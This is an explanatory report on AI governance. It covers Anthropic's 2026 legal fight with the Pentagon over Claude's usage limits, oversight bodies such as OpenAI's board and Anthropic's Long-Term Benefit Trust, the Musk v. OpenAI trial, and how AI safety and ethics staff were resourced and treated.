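Anthropic had loosened its terms for defence customers, who could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), both prohibitions were in force while the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and then its $200 million agreement. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the prohibitions and could not see what the department typed into Claude.

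In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also said that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Better models could eventually resolve the first objection, but resolving the second would also require Congress to act. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

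In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that every AI contract allow any lawful use. He thought that the president and the forces' commanders should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a supplier with a list of forbidden uses had a "veto power" over them. As an example, Emil Michael, his under secretary for research and engineering, said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested at a meeting in December that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception. If they did, his complaint was fair, since a commander with minutes to act can't wait for a company executive.

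Michael also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael took the executive's questioning as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic had no objection to the operation.

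On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If he didn't, the department would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to get Claude without restrictions. That law lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the military up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In March he issued formal designations that kept Anthropic out of the department's systems.

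### What rival labs agreed to

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The contract allows the department to use the models for all lawful purposes. Under the terms OpenAI published, the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After several days of criticism, OpenAI and the department added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

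OpenAI argued that running the models in its own cloud, keeping its safety software in place and involving engineers with security clearance would give better protection than a list of prohibitions. In an internal memo quoted in the California court's order, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater". The weapons clause refers to the department's own policy, so the department can loosen the limit by changing that policy, which would not have affected Anthropic's limit.

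xAI had already accepted all lawful uses in February. In April the technology news site The Information reported that Google had done the same for classified work, with wording against mass surveillance and unsupervised autonomous weapons but no right to veto the government's lawful decisions. The department therefore had several suppliers to turn to. In September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the switch was nearly complete.

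### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. One, from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, has broader wording, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review actions taken under it.

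In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found it undisputed that once the department has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't reach it, change it or shut it down. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude only days before he called the company a danger. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close". The government was also discussing with Anthropic how to use the company's newer model, Mythos.

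Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a proper hearing. She said the department was free to choose another supplier, but objected to penalties that went far beyond losing a contract. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic about the measures, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

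In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against the risk of "judicial management" of how the department obtained vital AI during a war. On 25 September, they ruled for the government by two votes to one.

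Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, whatever that person's motives. Bot Mutiny reports that he accepted that Anthropic's intentions were probably noble. Anthropic can't change an installed model, but he replied that the department would need newer versions, and Anthropic shapes each of those in training. OpenAI, Google and xAI also shape their new versions in training, but Anthropic differed from them in having openly refused two uses.

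Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on this point. She read the law as aimed at deliberate and deceptive subversion, such as sabotage, and as not covering "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

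The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority pointed out that the department had kept giving Anthropic work while the company spoke publicly about AI safety for years. Hegseth acted only when Anthropic turned down the contract term. Lin relied on the memo Michael wrote to justify the designation, in which he complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Given the timeline, Hegseth seems unlikely to have acted if Anthropic had signed. But the memo suggests that a company that refused quietly might have lost only the contract. Katsas's timeline doesn't rule that out, because Anthropic refused and spoke out at the same time.

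Both rulings stand, because they concern different laws. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing, noting that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

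### How long the restrictions held

The promises to limit police use of facial recognition have outlasted Google's and OpenAI's military restrictions, probably because the companies had less to lose by keeping them. American police departments buy from many small suppliers and have little power over a company the size of Microsoft. The Pentagon is a single customer with billions of dollars to spend, and in 2026 it showed it was willing to punish a supplier as well as replace it.

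| Restriction | Who had leverage | What the company promised | How long it held | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AI Principles | Staff in 2018; later, government customers | No weapons, and no surveillance that breaks international norms | June 2018 to February 2025 | Google removed the list, citing global competition in AI |
| IBM on facial recognition | Protesters and researchers | No general-purpose facial recognition for any customer | Since June 2020 | Not withdrawn, though IBM took on face matching for the British government in 2023 |
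| Amazon on facial recognition | Protesters and researchers | No police use for one year, with exceptions | Since June 2020 | Not withdrawn; Amazon extended it indefinitely in 2021 |
| Microsoft on facial recognition | Protesters and researchers; Congress could end it with a law | No sales to US police departments before a national law | Since June 2020 | Not withdrawn; Congress has passed no such law |
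| OpenAI's usage policy | OpenAI itself, with defence work in prospect | No military or warfare uses | Until January 2024 | OpenAI rewrote the policy to allow national-security work |
| Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | The Pentagon, which had other suppliers | No mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | Throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude, from 2024 | Anthropic kept the limits, and the Pentagon moved its work to rivals |

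## Who may say no: boards, ethics councils and ownership

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive. If a product makes money but endangers people who never bought it, none of them has a strong reason to stop it. Anthropic argued in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that the more a company's work helps or harms outsiders, the less the usual rules of corporate control serve those outsiders. Several AI companies have therefore given some power to people who do not stand to profit.

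To say no effectively, boards, ethics councils and owners need legal power, enough information to know when to use it, and some protection from the executives they may have to overrule.

| Arrangement | Legal power | Information | Who could remove its members |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's ethics board, agreed in 2014 | Reportedly, control of any human-level AI that DeepMind built | Not public | Not public |
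| Google's external council, 2019 | Advice only | What Google chose to show it | Google |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, until 2025 | Control of the company, including dismissal of the chief executive | Mostly what executives reported | A majority of the board |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board | Approval of each company's releases of the most capable models | What the two companies submitted | Not public |
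| OpenAI Foundation, since 2025 | Choice of the company's directors; its safety committee can stop a release | Nearly the same people sit on both boards | The Foundation's own board |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, since 2023 | Election of some directors, now four of seven | Notice of certain decisions, and a limited right to ask for more | Fellow trustees, when a one-year term ends |

### DeepMind's ethics board

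Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. When they sold the company to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, Google promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of weapons and to set up an ethics board.

In 2019 The Economist's sister magazine, 1843, reported that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale that gave this board control of any AGI DeepMind built. AGI did not exist, so the agreement gave the board nothing to decide in the meantime. Google never named the members. They reportedly met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, with Musk present. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Musk came away thinking that Google's executives had no intention of limiting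 their own power. That December he helped to found OpenAI as a counterweight to DeepMind.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for a legal structure like a nonprofit's, arguing that no single company should control powerful AI. But Google was paying for DeepMind's staff and computers, and its parent company had recently written off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debt. In April 2021, DeepMind's leaders told staff that Google had ended the talks. A review council made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work instead.

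The founders had the most bargaining power before the sale, when they could still refuse it. Afterwards they could only threaten to resign, which would have meant leaving behind their research and Google's computers.

A smaller DeepMind panel had more powers. In 2016 the company appointed independent reviewers for its health business, which made an app that warned hospital doctors of kidney injury. The reviewers could question staff, commission audits and publish their findings. In their 2018 report they asked how far the business could resist if its parent company told it to break a promise. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind the app would move to Google. DeepMind had promised never to link patients' data to Google accounts or products, and it said hospitals would still control the data, but the panel it had appointed to check on the business came to an end.

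### Google's outside council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. Google planned four meetings that year, where members would discuss the questions it brought them. They had no right to stop a project or to see one that Google didn't show them.

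Another member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, citing her views on transgender people and immigrants. Less than a year after the protests over Project Maven, critics also objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as planned "in the current environment".

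Google had wanted members with different political views, which is reasonable for an advisory council. But James's opponents saw her seat as an endorsement. The council had not yet done any useful work that might have outweighed their objection, so Google lost very little by closing it.

### OpenAI's nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors owed their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity. The founders soon decided that donations would not pay for enough computers, so in 2019 OpenAI created a company that the nonprofit controlled and that could take investors' money. Investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit (Murray and Andhov, 2026, *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*).

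The cap on investors' returns mattered only if OpenAI earned extraordinary sums, as it might if it built AGI. The cap gave investors less to gain from the most extreme outcomes, but below it they wanted the company to grow as any investor would, so the cap did little to reduce everyday competitive pressure.

The nonprofit's board was the stronger safeguard. It could dismiss the chief executive, and most of its members could not hold a financial stake in the company. OpenAI warned investors that it would be wise to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and more than $13 billion in all, but had no seat on the board. Yet the directors learned about the company mainly from its executives, and many employees held stakes that gained value as the business grew.

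### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI also created a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve any model above a certain level of capability before either company deployed it. A joint board may notice risks that one company would be inclined to overlook, but it can review only the models the companies submit.

In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, then confirmed that a small test had included an early version and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. Nobody has shown that the test hurt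 anyone, but Microsoft skipped the review without any immediate consequence.

OpenAI's directors struggled to find out what the safety board had approved. Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the Indian test from an employee as she left a board meeting where Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Altman also told the directors that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but when another director, Helen Toner, asked for the documents, she found that it had approved only one.

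### Five days in November 2023

By autumn 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, and together with Sutskever they made a majority. Sutskever had sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying.

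- On Friday 17 November, the four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman and three senior researchers resigned.
- On Saturday, investors pressed for Altman's return. One of them, Thrive Capital, had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so many staff stood to lose a large payout. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told them that the dismissal was due to "a breakdown in communication" and had nothing to do with safety practices.
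- On Sunday, Altman came to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as the new interim chief executive. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.
- On Monday, employees circulated a letter threatening to follow them unless Altman returned and the directors resigned. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone. Sutskever signed as well, and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.
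- Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, alongside Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft later received an observer's seat without a vote, which it gave up in July 2024.

Several facts supported the widespread view that this was a fight between safety and speed. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's, and Altman had tried to get her off the board. During the crisis, the directors asked Anthropic about a merger. According to the employees' letter, the directors also told OpenAI's leaders that destroying the company "would be consistent with the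 mission".

But the directors never said they had removed Altman to stop a dangerous model. Shear wrote that they had not removed him over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had the authority to remove Altman, but that his conduct did not require them to. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings.

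The complaint about candour partly concerned safety. In May 2024 Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. If she was right, they had reason to act even if they knew of no specific danger, because their job was to put the mission ahead of profit and they could not do it if they doubted what the chief executive told them.

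OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make his colleagues stay. Microsoft had the money, the computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much the same work there with no nonprofit board above them. Even directors who cared only about safety would have found it hard to hold out under those conditions. The directors also gave the staff no examples of what Altman had done, so people with large sums at stake had no evidence beyond the directors' word.

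### What the attorneys general required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. Former employees and charities objected. The plan also needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, because both have a duty to protect charitable assets. After talks with them, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to leave the nonprofit in control. It completed the conversion to a public benefit corporation on 28 October 2025.

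The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The profit cap disappeared, and the Foundation gave up its claim to all profits above it in return for ordinary shares, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

The attorneys general attached conditions:

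- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's safety and security committee can order extra safeguards or halt a model's release.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board but not sit on it.
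- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes certain major changes.

The committee's power to hold up a single model may prove more useful than the power to dismiss a chief executive, since using it doesn't put the whole company at risk. Public officials can also hold OpenAI to these promises, which nobody outside the company could do during the five days of 2023. But the Foundation may rarely disagree with the company it controls. Their boards are identical except for one person, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*.

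### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, left its board in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, and accused Microsoft of helping them. The case reached trial in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted the court to undo the 2025 conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award up to $134 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

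Emails and testimony in the case show that the founders discussed a for-profit company long before they created one. For six weeks in August and September 2017, Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever tried to agree on a structure. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever feared that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, and reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to stop Hassabis from gaining that kind of power. They also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. Musk then refused to keep funding OpenAI unless the others committed to the nonprofit.

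Altman testified that the founders had not wanted any one person to control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Brockman, whose stake is now worth about $30 billion, testified that the mission was his first priority, but his journal contained notes on how he might make a billion dollars. Musk's position was also awkward, because he had led a group of investors in a $97 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets in 2025 and was developing AI for profit at SpaceX.

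Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that his client's donations had created a charitable trust, which OpenAI's leaders broke when they turned to profit. He said the Foundation's remaining wealth was no defense, just as a bank robber can't defend himself by pointing to the money he left behind. He added that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts and had taken part in the talks about a for-profit subsidiary.

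On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Capital Brief reports that they found he had known of the conduct since 2021, and that a three-year limit had expired before he filed. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims. The claim against Microsoft failed because it depended on the breach-of-trust claim.

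The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing (The Decoder, 2026), so the court did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission, or whether Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves at a charity's expense. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The judge had said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). This could make an appeal difficult, according to Fortune (2026), because when Musk's time to sue ran out is a question of fact. Even a successful appeal on timing would not by itself settle the question about the mission.

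Murray and Andhov think the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce a nonprofit's duties. A donor may sue late or have interests of his own, as Musk did. The attorneys general are better placed to enforce those duties, but they negotiated over OpenAI's future structure without obtaining a public ruling on its past conduct.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders wrote an early version of the Long-Term Benefit Trust into the company's first investment documents in 2021. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic for failing to weigh its public purpose. The Trust is meant to give the public interest more weight by letting people with no financial stake in Anthropic choose some of its directors.

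In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe the trust they designed. Its five trustees control a special class of stock that lets them elect directors, at first one of five and later a majority. They may ask Anthropic for any information reasonably suited to their purpose, though the company can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets. Anthropic must also tell them in advance about certain major decisions. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors after consulting the directors and the chief executive.

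Anthropic and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of its shareholders can enforce the trust agreement. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe, which makes sense for an untested arrangement, but it also means that investors could weaken the Trust. The Trust's governing terms were still undisclosed in October 2026, when Anthropic was seeking investors for its share sale, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article. Outsiders therefore could not tell how easily investors could weaken the Trust.

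The trustees can't stop a model directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that they have no authority over daily management or strategy, and work mainly through advice and their choice of directors. Anthropic's own example was that the trustees could ensure its leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market. This could influence how executives plan over several years, but it would be less useful in the week before a risky release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, could block a release at that point.

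The Trust gained the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors in February 2026. In May one of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) infers from the company's charter that his resignation left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, with the chief executive breaking ties. The seat was still empty in late October, so the trustees went about five months without the board majority they were entitled to elect.

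When Anthropic sold shares to the public that November, a new charter also gave the founders more power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company belonging to the seven founders, with 50.1% of the general vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that this share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three founders remain in the company that holds it, whereas the Trust's share has no expiry date.

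The trustees face a further check on one of the Trust's four seats. If they choose someone for it, or remove its holder without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can object and put the decision to a vote of Anthropic's employees, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister. Stock-exchange rules would normally require independent members, but the Trust's power over the board exempts the company. If the committee objects and the employees agree, the trustees can freely choose only three directors, as many as the founders can. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

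One argument for giving employees this vote is that OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could defeat a board by threatening to leave, and a formal vote would let them object without wrecking the company. But employees who own shares have a financial interest in the outcome, and the Trust exists to bring in people who don't.

Anthropic's large outside investors have less formal power. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all without a general vote. Several investors also supply the company with chips or computing power, and their contracts give them rights over its financing. Zinner found no evidence that any had used those rights to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023 either, but it still decided much of the outcome by offering OpenAI's staff jobs.

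Mowshowitz also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The original five included Paul Christiano, a leading researcher on making AI follow human intentions. By October 2026 only the chair, the global health executive Neil Buddy Shah, remained of the five. He served with Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. They may judge executives and institutions well but would probably need outside help to challenge a technical claim that a model is safe.

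The fifth seat had been vacant since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might later work for the company has a reason not to antagonise its executives, though there is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee.

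No public dispute between the trustees and the executives has yet tested the Trust. The training delay of November 2026 did not test it, because the chief executive announced the delay himself.

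## What safety and ethics staff are given, and what happens when they object

Directors and trustees depend on the people who study and test an AI system to tell them about its risks. For example, an employee told an OpenAI director about Microsoft's test in India. Safety and ethics staff need computing power and time for their research, some influence over launches, and confidence that they can report bad news without losing their jobs. A company can announce a large safety effort but provide little of this support.

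### OpenAI's 20% promise

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and the company's head of alignment, Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Existing methods rely on people to judge what a model does, and people can't reliably judge work that is beyond them. OpenAI planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one, then use huge amounts of computing power (compute) to scale up its work. It hoped to solve the main technical problems in four years. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

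*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team, who all said it never got close to 20%. The team received an ordinary share of a budget that OpenAI revised every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker (quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*) that the team got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to four people who had worked on or closely with it. One researcher said most of that was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

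These figures don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI had promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its total was growing fast, so 2% of the total a few months later would have been a larger share of the 2023 amount. OpenAI also didn't specify in its promise when the compute would arrive. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the last schedule, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it expected many teams to work on. When US senators asked about the promise in summer 2024, the company replied that the compute had always been meant for safety work across the whole of OpenAI.

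According to Farrow and Marantz, when Leike complained to Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, she told him to stop pressing and said the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told Farrow and Marantz that the team had been "a pretty effective retention tool". If so, OpenAI benefited from the promise even though the researchers did not get the chips.

Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Most of Kahn's sources said the team had more trouble getting compute after the board crisis of November 2023, because Sutskever stopped coming to work and nobody else on the team had enough standing to argue for it. One said the trouble had begun earlier. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered that OpenAI would focus more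 on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. That approach lets researchers check their ideas against a real system, but it also ties safety work more closely to the next product. In October 2024 OpenAI closed another team, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for AGI.

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

Microsoft's ethics and society team helped designers apply the company's AI principles to particular products. In 2020 it had about 30 members, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to seven. Microsoft eliminated the team in March 2023, a month after launching its Bing chatbot, as part of 10,000 job cuts across the company.

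The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of the meeting about the first cut. John Montgomery, a vice-president for AI, told staff that Microsoft's chief executive and chief technology officer were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. When an employee asked him to reconsider, Montgomery said he probably wouldn't, because the pressure had not changed.

Microsoft replied that it still had an Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and that it had been adding people to this work for six years. In May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, said nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, a little over a third of them full-time. The cut was small by that count, but former members of the team said their job had been to turn the office's rules into design changes. In 2022 they had warned that an image generator for Bing could copy living artists' styles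 and reduce their income, and had proposed blocking the artists' names. They told Platformer that Microsoft began testing the product in several countries without adopting their proposals, though Microsoft said it had made changes to address the concern. Smith's total doesn't show whether anyone else took over this work.

### What ethics workers told interviewers

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied how people in such jobs get anything done. They interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Four worked in machine learning without that focus and gave some idea of how colleagues saw ethics staff. The researchers also spent about 40 hours observing talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

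Most ethics workers described friendly colleagues who said they wanted to help. But they usually had no power to require a change, so they had to persuade people, and three features of company life made this hard:

- Executives set launch dates, and product managers controlled the time and money. A team that consulted ethics staff after training its model often had no time left to fix anything.
- Companies rewarded staff for improving numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One intern had to prove that a platform would lose more money by not slowing harmful activity than by slowing it, and never saw evidence that strong.
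- Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships on which persuasion depended. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some participants found ways around these obstacles. One woman rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead offered to help them make a better product. This works when the ethical problem is also a flaw in the product. Several participants recalled cases where the right answer was not to use AI for a feature at all, and her approach would be less useful there. A few worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive cases to a committee, and they mostly liked this system.

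Without such a process, whoever raised a problem bore the risk personally. A man the researchers call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch one day, and nothing would protect him when he did. Several participants thought the risk was greater for women and people from minorities, who were also often the most committed to the work.

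Interviews can show how an objection gets lost, but not how often. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, or people with grievances may have been the most willing. Ali and colleagues did not compare products that ethics staff had changed with products they had not, so the interviews can't show how much harm the lost advice would have prevented. Participants also worked mainly on fairness and similar problems at large companies, and a frontier lab that fears its own models may treat its safety staff differently.

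### Timnit Gebru and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Many of the participants mentioned Timnit Gebru. In 2020, two years after *Gender Shades*, her study of errors in face analysis, she was co-leading Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. That year the two of them, the linguist Emily Bender and others wrote the paper "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". They warned that ever larger language models used a great deal of energy and absorbed prejudice from text collections too big for anyone to check. They also expected readers to mistake the models' fluent output for understanding. Google was already using language models in its search engine.

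Google managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said. She wrote that if Google could not meet her conditions, she would arrange a leaving date after her holiday. In early December a manager replied that Google would not meet them and was accepting her resignation, effective immediately. The manager also objected to an email in which Gebru had told an internal women's group that Google's diversity efforts were futile.

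Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the authors had submitted the paper only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. The two accounts mostly agree on the events. Gebru had raised the possibility of leaving, but Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason for it, which is closer to a dismissal than a resignation.

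Dean's criticism of the paper had some merit. In 2021 Google researchers calculated that a carbon emissions estimate it cited was 88 times too high for the Google model in question. Peer review and later papers exist to correct such errors, and the conference's own reviewers accepted the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that internal reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature review.

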